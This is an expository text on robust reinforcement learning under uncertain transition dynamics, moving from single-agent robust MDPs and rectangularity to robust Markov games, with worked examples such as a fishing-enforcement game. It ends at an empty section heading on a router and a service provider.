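# Environment uncertainty in multi-agent reinforcement learning and its single-agent origins

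## Planning for uncertain dynamics with one agent, and the step to several

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. Most of this learning takes place in a simulator, where experience is easy to collect and a robot's mistakes do no physical damage. But no simulator matches the real world exactly, so an agent that has come to depend on the simulator's details can fail in the real world. Environment uncertainty means not knowing exactly how the environment responds to actions. The unknowns may be the probabilities of moving from one situation to another, or the physical parameters behind those probabilities, such as a mass or a friction coefficient.

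The theory of how a single agent can act well under this kind of uncertainty dates back to the 1970s and took its present form in 2005. Since 2011, researchers have been extending it to multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents act in one environment and each agent's results depend on what the others do. Nearly all the definitions in the multi-agent work come from the single-agent theory.

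### Markov decision processes and the gap between simulator and reality

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of one agent acting step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition kernel, which gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state will be s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. If the process has no fixed end, a discount factor γ below 1 gives later rewards less weight, which keeps the total finite.

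Write V(s) for the best expected total from state s onwards. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all next states s′. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess at V, computing the right-hand side for every state, and repeating with the results as the new guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

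All of this assumes that the agent knows the true P. In practice it has a nominal kernel P⁰, which comes either from a simulator built on simplified physics or from a model fitted to limited data. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warn that optimal solutions may be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and that in many practical problems the estimates are far from accurate. Optimisation makes the problem worse because it selects the action with the highest computed value, so it tends to choose actions that errors in P⁰ make look better than they are.

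### The robust Markov decision process

Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui replaced the single kernel with an uncertainty set, the set of transition kernels that the agent wants to be prepared for. (Operations researchers often call it an ambiguity set.) The solution to a robust Markov decision process is the policy whose expected reward is highest under the worst kernel in that set. An imaginary adversary, "nature", sees the policy and then picks the kernel that gives it the lowest expected reward. The policy will do at least this well under every kernel in the set, including the true one if the set contains it.

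The robust Bellman equation differs from the ordinary one in a single place:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

U(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions that nature may choose from after action a in state s. The inner minimum is the robust backup, which replaces the ordinary expected value of the next state with the lowest expected value over the distributions in U(s, a).

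Iyengar proved in *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), the technical report that preceded the journal article, that most of the ordinary theory still holds after this change. Each pass of robust value iteration still shrinks the error by the factor γ, so the procedure converges to a unique answer. The agent also loses nothing by restricting itself to deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. One exception is the linear programming method for solving decision processes. Its robust version is no longer a convex problem, and Iyengar found no tractable substitute.

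### The total variation backup, worked through

How hard the inner minimum is to compute depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. Much of the multi-agent literature uses total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into another, or half the sum of their absolute differences. The set then contains every distribution within a radius σ of the nominal one. This makes the minimum easy to find, because nature's best move is to shift σ of probability from the most valuable states the action can reach to the least valuable state overall.

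Suppose four states are worth 10, 6.5, 6 and 0. A risky action reaches the states worth 10, 6 and 0 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a safe action always reaches the state worth 6.5. If we ignore immediate rewards and discounting, the risky action with σ = 0 is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 6.8, which is more than the safe action's 6.5.

Now let σ = 0.1. For the risky action, nature moves 0.1 of probability from the state worth 10 to the state worth 0, which leaves 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 5.8. For the safe action, it moves 0.1 from the state worth 6.5 to the state worth 0, which leaves 0.9 × 6.5 = 5.85, so the safe action is now better. The risky action loses 10 units of value per unit of σ and the safe one only 6.5, so the choice flips where 6.8 − 10σ = 6.5 − 6.5σ, at σ of about 0.086. An agent with a total variation set in effect penalizes each action for the gap between its best outcome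 and the worst outcome anywhere.

A computer can do the same calculation by searching over one number. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, write the robust backup as

max over α of [ Σ P⁰(s′ | s, a) · min(V(s′), α) − σ · (α − min V) ]

where min V is the lowest value of any state. The number α is a ceiling on the values. For the risky action at σ = 0.1 the best ceiling is 10, which gives 6.8 − 0.1 × 10 = 5.8 as before. At σ = 0.6 nature has more than enough budget to empty the state worth 10 and starts on the state worth 6. The best ceiling falls to 6, and the formula gives 4.8 − 3.6 = 1.2. This replaces an optimisation over whole probability distributions, which would be expensive with many states.

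The "safe" action always reaches its destination in the simulator, but the total variation set lets nature divert it to the worst state in the whole process. This is questionable, because that state may be one that no action could physically reach from there. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, an information-theoretic measure used in both 2005 papers, is infinite for any distribution that puts probability where the nominal one has none. Around a deterministic transition, a Kullback–Leibler set of any finite radius therefore contains only that transition, and the value of the safe action would stay at 6.5. The choice of distance is thus a substantive assumption about which errors the simulator can make, including whether it can miss transitions that are possible in the real environment.

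### How large a set, and at what cost

When the nominal kernel is estimated from data, the radius can be calculated statistically. Iyengar uses the fact that 2n times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated distributions approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, where n is the number of observations of the given state and action. For a confidence level ω, the radius is F⁻¹(ω)/(2n), where F is the chi-squared distribution function with one degree of freedom fewer than there are states. The radius therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) also build a confidence region from a history of observations, so that their policy performs at least as well as its computed worst case with a probability chosen in advance. No such method exists when a simulator is wrong because it omits something, such as wind, so the modeller has to choose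 the radius by judgement.

Iyengar tested the method on randomly generated stopping problems, in which the agent decides at every step whether to stop and collect a payment or pay to continue. Under the nominal kernel, the robust policy at 95% confidence earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy. In the worst case, it earned more than two and a half times as much. The direction of both results is guaranteed because each policy is optimal on its own criterion, but their sizes suggest that the worst-case gain is worth the nominal loss. Iyengar explains this by suggesting that the two policies may differ in only a few critical states. The experiments were small, and Iyengar described them as preliminary.

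Computing time is a lesser obstacle, since even a fivefold slowdown is tolerable in return for a guarantee. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003) put the extra computing time at practically nothing in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a conference paper that preceded their article. Iyengar measured a larger increase. On problems with 500 states, robust and ordinary value iteration both needed about 150 passes, and the robust version took a little under twice as long. At 2,000 states it took nearly five times as long (650 seconds against 136), with code that Iyengar had not optimised.

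### Why the recursion needs rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation takes its minimum separately at every state and action. This needs justification because, in the original problem, nature picks only one kernel for the whole process.

For a fixed policy, the recursion finds the next-state probabilities at each state that lower the policy's value the most. Together, these choices form a single transition kernel. If that kernel belongs to the uncertainty set, the recursion has found a real worst case. If it does not, the recursion still gives a valid lower bound, but that bound can be lower than the policy's value under every kernel in the set.

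Rectangularity rules this out. It assumes that nature's choice at one state, or at one state and action, never restricts its choice at another, so the stitched kernel always belongs to the set. *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) shows that there is little room for a weaker assumption. It reduces the question to whether the set satisfies simultaneous solvability, which requires that, whatever values the states have, a single kernel in the set is worst at every state. When rewards may depend on the next state, the only convex sets that satisfy this condition are rectangular.

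The assumption has a stronger and a weaker form. In the stronger form, the set is (s,a)-rectangular, and nature chooses a distribution separately for each state and action. Wiesemann and colleagues analysed the weaker, more general form, in which the set is s-rectangular. Nature still chooses separately for each state, but it must choose the distributions for all the actions in that state together, for example under a shared budget.

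The difference affects what the agent should do. For example, an agent may face two doors, both open in the simulator. An open door leads to a state worth 10 and a locked one to a state worth 0. If nature may move all the probability for each action separately, it locks both doors, and the agent gets 0 whatever it does. If nature may move a total probability of only 1 across the two actions, it can lock one door for certain or each door half the time. It will then lock the left door against an agent that always goes left, but an agent that chooses by coin toss gets through half the time, for an expected value of 5.

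This is why the optimal policy for an s-rectangular set may have to randomise, while an (s,a)-rectangular set always has a deterministic optimum. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) add in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* that the shared budget makes the model less pessimistic and typically leads to better policies when the set comes from data. The s-rectangular model used to be much slower to solve, but their algorithms handle several common s-rectangular sets, often only a logarithmic factor more slowly than an ordinary decision process.

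### What rectangularity loses

Real uncertainties tend to be correlated across states. If a warehouse floor is more slippery than the simulator assumes, it is more slippery everywhere, and a rectangular uncertainty set cannot represent that correlation.

Rectangularity can make a robust agent too cautious. Suppose a robot has to brake on a ramp and then push a crate across the floor, and the ramp and floor are either both slick or both rough. If they are slick, it brakes successfully with probability 0.5 and pushes successfully with probability 0.9. If they are rough, these probabilities are swapped. Either way, it completes both tasks with probability 0.45. A rectangular uncertainty set also allows a slick ramp with a rough floor, so the robust backup gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The robust agent would therefore choose a detour that works with probability 0.4, even though the direct route is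 more likely to succeed whether the surfaces are slick or rough.

The link between the two places makes the recursion inexact only because slickness hurts in one and helps in the other. If the slick floor were worse in both, one kernel would be worst everywhere and the recursion would be exact. Some non-rectangular models exploit this. In r-rectangular sets, every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of a few shared factors, and nature varies the factors. As long as rewards do not depend on the next state, a factor that is bad for one state and action is bad for all of them, and dynamic programming works. But Grand-Clément and colleagues also prove that the answer then equals the one for the smallest rectangular set containing the original, so the non-rectangular model is no less pessimistic than that rectangular one.

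Dropping the recursion also has drawbacks. Ho and colleagues note that for general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP. The best policy may also need to depend on past states and actions.

Memory matters because of a second kind of link, across time. Iyengar illustrates it with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. The agent learns first whether a drawn ball is green, and later what colour it is. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3, whatever the proportion. Under rectangularity, however, nature may choose the proportion anew at each stage. It first makes all 60 balls green, so that the drawn ball is non-green with probability 1/3. If the ball is not green, nature then makes all 60 blue, so that red again has probability 1/3. The recursion therefore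 values the bet at 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

An agent could learn an unknown friction that stays constant, but experience is of no use if nature chooses the friction afresh at each visit to a state. Iyengar proves that any policy that looks only at the current state has the same worst-case performance under both models. If nature is constant, however, such policies are not optimal, because the agent would do better to adapt. Whether the fresh-choice model is reasonable depends on how quickly conditions change compared with how soon the agent returns to a state. In Iyengar's examples, road traffic may well have changed by the time a driver returns to a junction, whereas a packet in a data network can come back long before anything has changed.

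### Adversarial training and domain randomisation

Robust value iteration visits every state, which is impractical for a walking robot because its state is a long list of joint angles and velocities. The theory also requires a distribution over next states, but the simulator returns a single next state. Practitioners mostly rely on two approximations.

In adversarial training, a second neural network learns alongside the agent. It disturbs the dynamics, for instance by pushing on the robot's limbs, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, proposed by Lerrel Pinto and colleagues in 2017, is a well-known version. The uncertainty set is implicit and contains all the dynamics that the permitted disturbances can produce, but the agent trains only against the disturbances that the second network has learned.

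Domain randomisation trains an agent in many simulated environments whose parameters (masses, friction, motor strength) the designer draws at random, usually anew for each episode. The agent maximises its average reward over the draws rather than its worst-case reward. Each draw applies to every state for a whole episode, so the dynamics in different states stay linked, whereas rectangularity treats them as independent. For that reason, *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) describes domain randomisation as a weaker, relaxed variant of the rectangular model.

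Kim and Sreenath recently compared training methods side by side, with a simulated two-legged walker as one test bed. They scaled the walker's mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time between 0.5 and 1.5 times the nominal value, treating 0.8 to 1.2 as the familiar range. Outside that range, performance collapsed under ordinary training. Domain randomisation slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, and adversarial training was unstable.

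The other test bed is a simulated quadrotor that has to steer a load hanging from a cable along a set path. The familiar conditions had loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. The unfamiliar ones had a 0.5 kg load on a 1 m cable, with random forces twice as large.

| Training method | Tracking error, familiar (cm) | Tracking error, unfamiliar (cm) | Crashes, unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
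| Ordinary (PPO, a standard learning algorithm) | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| Domain randomisation | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| Adversarial training | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| Training on the worst-performing simulators (EPOpt) | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| Kim and Sreenath's method (RAPO) | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

The tracking errors cover only the flights that did not crash, so they make the crash-prone methods look better than they were. The two established methods, domain randomisation and adversarial training, clearly beat ordinary training under unfamiliar conditions, but both still crashed at least one flight in nine. Domain randomisation crashed less often than adversarial training, although it is the cruder method.

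RAPO combines the two approaches. It samples from a collection of simulators with different parameters, giving more weight to those in which the current policy does badly. A small network also estimates how strongly to tilt the distribution of predicted next states towards those with low value, within a limit on Kullback–Leibler divergence. Using several simulators also avoids the problem with deterministic transitions, since deterministic simulators that disagree together act like a single random simulator. RAPO needs more computation per step. Its perfect score was reported by its own developers and achieved in simulation, so it is stronger evidence that the older methods are weak than that the problem is solved.

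### From one agent to several

Adversarial training already puts two learners with exactly opposed interests into one environment. The general model for such situations is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. It has a set of states and n agents, each with its own set of actions. At every step, all agents act simultaneously, and their choices form a joint action **a**. The current state s and the joint action determine the probabilities P(s′ | s, **a**) of the next state and a separate reward rᵢ(s, **a**) for each agent i. The agents' interests may be shared, opposed or mixed. With one agent, a Markov game is a Markov decision process.

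With several agents, "the best policy" has no clear meaning because each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. Game theory uses equilibria instead. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent policies, one per agent, from which no agent can raise its own expected reward by deviating alone. A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) relaxes the independence by letting a mediator draw the joint action from a shared distribution. It requires that no agent can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator.

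Two drivers meeting at a crossroads illustrate the difference between a Nash equilibrium and a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). A driver who goes while the other waits gets 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and if both go they crash and get −10 each. If both obey a traffic light that lets each go half the time while the other waits, each averages 0.5. If one driver ignored the light while the other obeyed it, always going would average 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5 and always waiting would get 0. Both are worse than 0.5, so obeying the light is a CCE. Without a light, the only Nash equilibrium that treats the drivers alike has each going with probability 1/11, and both average 0. Every Nash equilibrium is also a CCE, but finding a CCE is easier than finding a Nash equilibrium, which is the main reason learning algorithms so often aim for a CCE.

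The bridge back to the single-agent theory is a simple observation. Hold the policies of all agents except i fixed, and suppose that those policies depend only on the current state. Average over what the others do, and agent i faces the transition kernel

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of the others, π₋ᵢ for the probabilities with which they take them, and the sum runs over all combinations of those actions. The result is the induced kernel. Averaging the reward in the same way gives agent i an ordinary Markov decision process, and its best response to the others is an optimal policy for that process. A Nash equilibrium is then a set of policies, each optimal in the decision process that the others create. This is the basis of the analogy, and it is why the Bellman equation, value iteration and the robust backup all have multi-agent versions.

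The analogy holds only while the other agents' policies stay fixed. Suppose two robots lift a crate onto a shelf and succeed with probability 0.9 if both lift and 0.2 if only one does. For a robot that lifts, the induced probability of success is 0.55 if its partner lifts half the time and 0.83 if its partner lifts nine times in ten, even though the crate and shelf are the same. The partner's policy also affects how much a simulator error matters. If the true probability of success when both lift is 0.7 rather than 0.9, the 0.55 estimate is too high by 0.10 and the 0.83 estimate by 0.18.

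With several agents, the worst case over an uncertainty set can be taken before or after averaging over the others' actions, a choice that does not arise with a single agent. In a simplified version of the crate example, two lifters always succeed and one always fails. Success is worth 10 and failure 0, the partner lifts half the time, and σ = 0.1. Taking the worst case for each joint action first gives 9 when both lift and 0 when only one does, since a certain failure cannot get worse. The average is 4.5. Averaging first gives a success probability of 0.5, which the worst case lowers to 0.4, for a value of 4. Shi and colleagues take the worst case first in their robust Markov games, in which each agent judges policies by its own worst case over its own uncertainty set. With the same simulator and radius, averaging first makes the agent more pessimistic.

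In all of these models, environment uncertainty means uncertainty about P alone. An agent computing its best response knows the current state, its own rewards and the other agents' policies. This excludes noisy observations, which hide the state without changing P; uncertain rewards, which leave the agent unsure what an outcome is worth; and uncertainty about the other agents' policies, which makes the induced kernel uncertain even when the agent knows P exactly.

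## A fishing game in which a tiny change in the environment changes the outcome

Shi and colleagues argue for robust Markov games with a small example in which two almost identical environments lead to opposite outcomes. Each round, a fisher chooses between legal and illegal fishing, and a police officer chooses between patrolling and staying in. The state, a number from 0 to 100, counts the fisher's punishments so far, and at 100 the fisher loses the licence. Illegal fishing raises the count by one with probability p, while legal fishing never changes it. The officer's choice does not affect the count, so patrolling does not make punishment more likely.

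The payoffs per round are as follows, with the fisher's first:

| | Officer stays in | Officer patrols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal fishing | −1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Illegal fishing, punished | −20, 1 | −20, 1 |
| Illegal fishing, unpunished | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |

On average, illegal fishing gives the fisher −20p. Against illegal fishing, the officer gets 1 by staying in and p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3 = 3 − 2p by patrolling. These averages are the same in every state, even at 100, so losing the licence does not lower the fisher's average payoff. Expected future payoffs therefore don't depend on what happens this round, and we can solve each round on its own.

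The fisher compares −1 with −20p. The two are equal at p = 0.05, so the fisher breaks the law below that value and obeys it above. The officer's best response follows from the fisher's choice. Against illegal fishing a patrol earns 3 − 2p, which is more than 1, and against legal fishing the officer does better to stay in. Shi and colleagues place one city on each side of the threshold:

| | City A (p = 0.049) | City B (p = 0.051) |
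| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium | Illegal fishing, patrol | Legal fishing, no patrol |
| Fisher's payoff per round | −0.98 | −1 |
| Officer's payoff per round | 2.902 | 1 |
| Punishments in the long run | 100, after about 2,040 rounds on average | 0 |

The two transition kernels are at most 0.002 apart in total variation distance. The fisher's equilibrium payoff changes by only 0.02, but the officer's falls by about two thirds. At exactly p = 0.05, the fisher is indifferent, both outcomes are equilibria, and with suitable mixtures the officer's equilibrium payoff can be anything from 1 to 2.9.

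The game is an odd model of policing, since the officer earns the most by patrolling while illegal fishing goes unpunished. It is useful because we can check every number by hand.

### Why a single agent's value cannot jump

With one agent, a small error in the kernel can only cause a small change in the optimal value. This follows from the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that two models have the same rewards but kernels up to σ apart in total variation distance. The value of any fixed policy then differs between the models by at most

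γσ / (1 − γ)²

At each step, at most σ of the probability goes to the wrong states, which reduces future reward by at most σ/(1 − γ). The discounted sum of these losses also bounds the change in the optimal value. The policy that was optimal in the first model loses at most this sum in the second, so the second model's optimal value is lower by at most the same amount. Swapping the two models shows that it is also higher by at most that amount.

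The lemma overstates the loss when the horizon is long, because it counts probability that has already diverged between the two models as if it could diverge again. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the exact worst-case loss, which for H steps without discounting is H − (1 − (1 − σ)^H)/σ. An example with two states reaches this worst case. In one model, the agent always stays in a state that pays 1 per step. In the other, it moves with probability σ at each step to a state that pays nothing, and stays there permanently. With σ = 0.002, the expected total falls from 100 to 90.7 over 100 steps, a loss of 9.3, and from 1,000 to 432 over 1,000 steps, a loss of 568. The original lemma bounds these losses at 9.9 and 999.

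If the process never ends and only the long-run average counts, continuity fails in the same example because any leak, however small, drops the average from 1 to 0. Continuity in the kernel therefore depends on a discount factor, a fixed horizon, or some restriction on which transitions can appear.

It also depends on how we measure a small error. Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, prove continuity under total variation distance with mild assumptions, but need further restrictions for weaker notions of closeness. Total variation is a demanding measure when states are continuous. If two deterministic simulators always predict positions for a boat that differ by one millimetre, the total variation distance between them is the maximum possible, because their predictions never coincide.

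Kara and Yüksel also separate the continuity of the optimal value from the more practical question of how well a policy designed for the wrong model performs in the true one. Lobel and Parr show that such a policy falls short of the true optimum by at most twice the simulation-lemma bound. The optimal policy itself can still change abruptly. The fisher's policy switches at p = 0.05, which is harmless to the fisher because the two actions are worth almost the same there.

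### Opposed interests keep the value continuous, mixed interests do not

Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, behave like single-agent problems in this respect. The value of such a game is the expected payoff the first player can guarantee. In a one-round game, if no entry of the payoff table changes by more than ε, the payoff each strategy guarantees changes by at most ε, and so does the value. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) lists continuity among the standard properties of these one-round values. An inequality in *Definable zero-sum stochastic games* (2013) extends the argument to discounted games with many rounds. If payoffs are scaled to a per-round average, the values of two games differ by no more than their one-round problems do. For a kernel error of σ, the same reasoning gives the single-agent bound, γσ/(1 − γ)².

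Without discounting, the leak is a problem here too. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) cites a 2003 proof by Solan that long-run values converge as the transition probabilities do, provided that no new transitions appear. It leaves open whether the players also have strategies that stay approximately optimal in all the nearby games. For parity games, in which the winner depends on which states recur infinitely often, *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games* (2011) shows that the value is continuous only if the perturbed game keeps the same set of possible transitions.

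The fishing game is general-sum, meaning that the players' interests need be neither identical nor opposed. In a zero-sum game, a player who is nearly indifferent between two actions cannot hurt the opponent much by switching, because the player gains whatever the opponent loses. This does not hold in general-sum games. In city A, the fisher's choice between legal and illegal fishing changes the fisher's payoff by 0.02 and that of the officer, who can adjust to it, by about 1.9. The fisher's equilibrium payoff is therefore continuous in p, while the officer's jumps.

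### What the second player adds

Shi and colleagues present the example as evidence that the need for robustness is more acute with several agents, but it supports that claim less well than it first appears to. The fisher's payoff does not depend on the officer, so a fisher alone would switch at the same p. The contrast between a lost licence and a clean record is thus a single-agent effect, like the flip between the risky and the safe action in the previous section. Adding a second player introduces someone with a large stake in a decision that hardly matters to the person making it.

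The officer's loss also requires the fisher to learn afresh in city B. If both players carry their city A policies into city B, the fisher gets −1.02 instead of −0.98 and the officer 2.898 instead of 2.902. These changes are far from the catastrophic drop in payoffs that Shi and colleagues warn may occur when an equilibrium learned in a simulator is used in a slightly different real environment. More generally, a small change in the environment has little effect on payoffs when every policy is fixed, because no player reacts to the change and the simulation lemma applies to each player's payoff separately.

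If only one player adapts, the officer can do worse than in either equilibrium. For example, if the fisher relearns in city B and switches to legal fishing while the officer keeps patrolling, the officer gets 0.

### An equilibrium of a nearby model is almost an equilibrium

The equilibrium from city A is an approximate equilibrium in city B, where the fisher can gain only 0.02 per round by deviating and the officer can gain nothing. *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (Subramanian, Sinha and Mahajan, 2021) proves that, in general, an equilibrium of one Markov game is an approximate equilibrium of a slightly different one. The theorem concerns Markov perfect equilibria, in which each player's policy depends only on the current state and the policies form a Nash equilibrium from every starting state.

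Suppose that a model's rewards are within ε of the true ones and its kernel is within σ of the true one in total variation distance, for every state and joint action. If the players use an equilibrium of the model in the true game, then no player can gain more than

α = 2ε + 2γσ · span(r) / (1 − γ)

by deviating alone. Here span(r) is the difference between the player's highest and lowest reward in the model, and payoffs are again per-round averages.

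The proof holds the other players' policies fixed and compares player i's induced kernel in the model with the one in the true game. The two kernels differ by at most σ, because each averages over the others' actions and an average of errors no larger than σ is also no larger than σ. Player i's policy is a best response in the model, so by the single-agent result it is nearly a best response in the true game. The factor of 2 arises because the model may overestimate the value of the player's own policy and underestimate the value of the best alternative. The number of players does not appear in the bound, but the model must be accurate for every joint action.

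In a discounted version of the fishing game, the expected reward from illegal fishing differs by 20 × 0.002 = 0.04 between the cities. A sharper form of the theorem replaces the span of the rewards with the span of the model's values, which is zero here because all states have the same value. This makes the kernel term zero and the bound 0.08, four times the true figure of 0.02.

Subramanian and colleagues test the theorem on a game with three states, two players and γ = 0.9, using a model whose rewards are off by up to 0.01 and whose transition kernel is off by up to 0.05. If the players use the model's equilibrium in the true game, they can gain at most 0.0053 and 0.0028, respectively, by changing strategy alone. The sharper bounds on these gains are 0.034 and 0.030, about six and eleven times the true values. The formula above, which uses only the range of rewards, gives a bound of 0.83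 for the first player, whose rewards in the model span only 0.90. The simple formula therefore establishes continuity but may give almost no information about a particular game. The sharper bounds are more useful, but computing them requires solving the model first.

A guarantee about incentives is also weaker than a guarantee about payoffs. Subramanian and colleagues ask whether the payoffs from such an approximate equilibrium must be close to those of some exact equilibrium of the true game. They write that they do not know the answer in general, but for two-player zero-sum games they prove that no player ends up more than α below the game's value.

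The fishing game rules out any general bound that depends only on the size of the model's error and shrinks to zero with it. If the true p is just above 0.05 and the model's p is just below, the error can be as small as we like. The model's equilibrium still gives the officer about 2.9 in the true game, where the only exact equilibrium gives 1.

For one fixed game, however, Subramanian and colleagues show that as models converge to the true game, any limit of the models' equilibria is an exact equilibrium of that game. In city B, a model gives exactly the right equilibrium once its p is within 0.001 of the true 0.051. Subramanian and colleagues also cite a 2010 result by Doraszelski and Escobar that almost all Markov games have finitely many equilibria, and that equilibria of nearby games can approximate them. The game at p = 0.05 is an exception because it has infinitely many equilibria.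 Such exact ties are rare, but a modeller who knows p only to within 0.005 cannot tell whether a city like B is above or below 0.05.

### Worst-case planning moves the threshold

In the robust version of the game, each player assumes only that p lies within σ = 0.005 of a nominal value p⁰. Shi and colleagues look for a robust Nash equilibrium, in which no player can raise its own worst-case payoff by deviating alone. A high p is the worst case for both players, because punishment lowers the fisher's payoff by 20 and a patrolling officer's by 2. The fisher's worst-case payoff from illegal fishing is −20 × 0.054 = −1.08 in city A and −1.12 in city B. Legal fishing yields −1 in both cities, so the fisher obeys the law, the officer stays in, and the two cities now have the same equilibrium.

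This agreement depends on the two cities' values of p⁰. The robust game is the ordinary game played at p⁰ + σ, so the fisher now switches where 20(p⁰ + σ) = 1, which is at p⁰ = 0.05 − σ, or 0.045. For nominal values of 0.044 and 0.046, the robust equilibria are illegal fishing with a patrol and legal fishing without one, and the officer's worst-case payoff drops from 2.902 to 1, as before. With a radius below 0.001, even the original two cities would still have different equilibria. No choice of σ can remove the threshold, because the fisher has only two actions and must switch from one to the other somewhere.

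If p in city A really is 0.049, the fisher gets 0.02 less per round under the robust equilibrium than under the ordinary one, and the officer gets 1.902 less. The robust equilibrium makes the officer's payoff consistent across the two cities by giving the officer the lower payoff in both.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the example also departs from the definition of robust Markov games in the rest of their paper, where rewards are known and only the kernel varies, within a total variation set. In the fishing game, p matters only through the fines. If we fix the average rewards at their nominal values and vary only the kernel, every state has the same value, so the worst case is no worse than the nominal case and the threshold stays at 0.05.

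We could make the fine depend on the transition kernel by adding a "just punished" state and charging the fisher 20 on arrival. But a total variation set would then include kernels that sometimes send a law-abiding fisher there too. In the worst case, legal fishing would be worth −1 − 20σ and illegal fishing −20p⁰ − 20σ. The −20σ terms cancel, so the better choice would again switch at p⁰ = 0.05, whatever the radius σ. The threshold can move only if the uncertainty set rules out punishment for legal fishing, as the interval for p does and a Kullback–Leibler set would.

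## A queue whose two controllers fear opposite errors

In the fishing game, a high chance of punishment is the worst case for both the fisher and the officer. This is unusual, because agents with different rewards are generally harmed by different errors in the simulator. *Discounted Robust Stochastic Games and an Application to Queueing Control* (Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall, 2011) lets each player plan for its own worst case, as does most later work. It extends the robust games of Aghassi and Bertsimas (2006), which last a single round and have uncertain payoffs. Its example is a queue in a computer network, where one controller plans for service to be faster than intended and the other plans for it to be slower.

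### The robust Markov game

A robust Markov game has the states, agents, actions and rewards of an ordinary Markov game, but an uncertainty set instead of a single transition kernel. All players know the set, and none of them has probabilities over its members. They are cautious only about the environment. As in any Nash equilibrium, each player takes the other players' policies as given. Player i's values then satisfy

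Vᵢ(s) = max over πᵢ of min over P in U(s) of Σ π(**a** | s) · [ rᵢ(s, **a**) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, **a**) Vᵢ(s′) ]

The outer sum runs over joint actions, and π(**a** | s) is the probability that the players, choosing independently, arrive at **a**. This is the single-agent robust Bellman equation with the other players' choices averaged in. The minimum uses player i's own values, so nature looks for the kernel that is worst for player i in particular. (Kardeş and colleagues write the equation with costs, which swaps the maximum and the minimum, and they also allow the payoffs to be uncertain.)

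A robust Markov perfect equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which every player's policy attains this maximum in every state. Later papers usually call it a robust Nash equilibrium.

U(s) covers all joint actions in a state together, so the uncertainty is s-rectangular. Nature knows the probabilities with which the players randomise but not the actions they draw, so randomising can protect a player against nature as well as against the other players, as with the two doors. Shi and colleagues let nature choose separately for each joint action, which removes the protection against nature. They also allow each agent its own uncertainty radius, so agents can differ in caution as well as in interests.

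Kardeş and colleagues assume that nature makes a new choice at every visit to a state, so the players have nothing to learn. They restrict the players to stationary policies, which use the same probabilities at every visit, and leave open whether this restriction makes the players worse off.

### Why an equilibrium exists

The proof has two steps. The first step fixes every player's policy except player i's. Player i then faces a robust Markov decision process, and Iyengar's contraction result implies that each state has exactly one robust value.

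The second step is to look for policies that are best responses to one another. A rule assigns to each joint policy the set of all robust best responses to it. An equilibrium is a fixed point of this rule, meaning a joint policy that belongs to its own set of best responses. Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists under three conditions.

- Every joint policy must have at least one best response. It does, because a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a maximum.
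- Any mixture of two best responses must also be a best response. Under one fixed kernel, a player's expected payoff is linear in its own action probabilities. The worst case is the lowest of many linear functions, so a mixture does at least as well as the average of the two policies it combines. If both are optimal, so is the mixture.
- Best responses must not disappear in the limit. If a sequence of joint policies converges and so do the best responses to them, the limit must be a best response too. Nature's choice of kernel can jump when the policies change slightly, but the worst-case payoff can't, because a small change in the policies has a small effect under all kernels at once.

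The theorem assumes finitely many players, states and actions, and a closed and bounded uncertainty set for each state. Kardeş and colleagues note that it still holds if some players ignore the uncertainty, so a cautious router can be in equilibrium with a service provider who trusts the simulator.

### The router and the service provider

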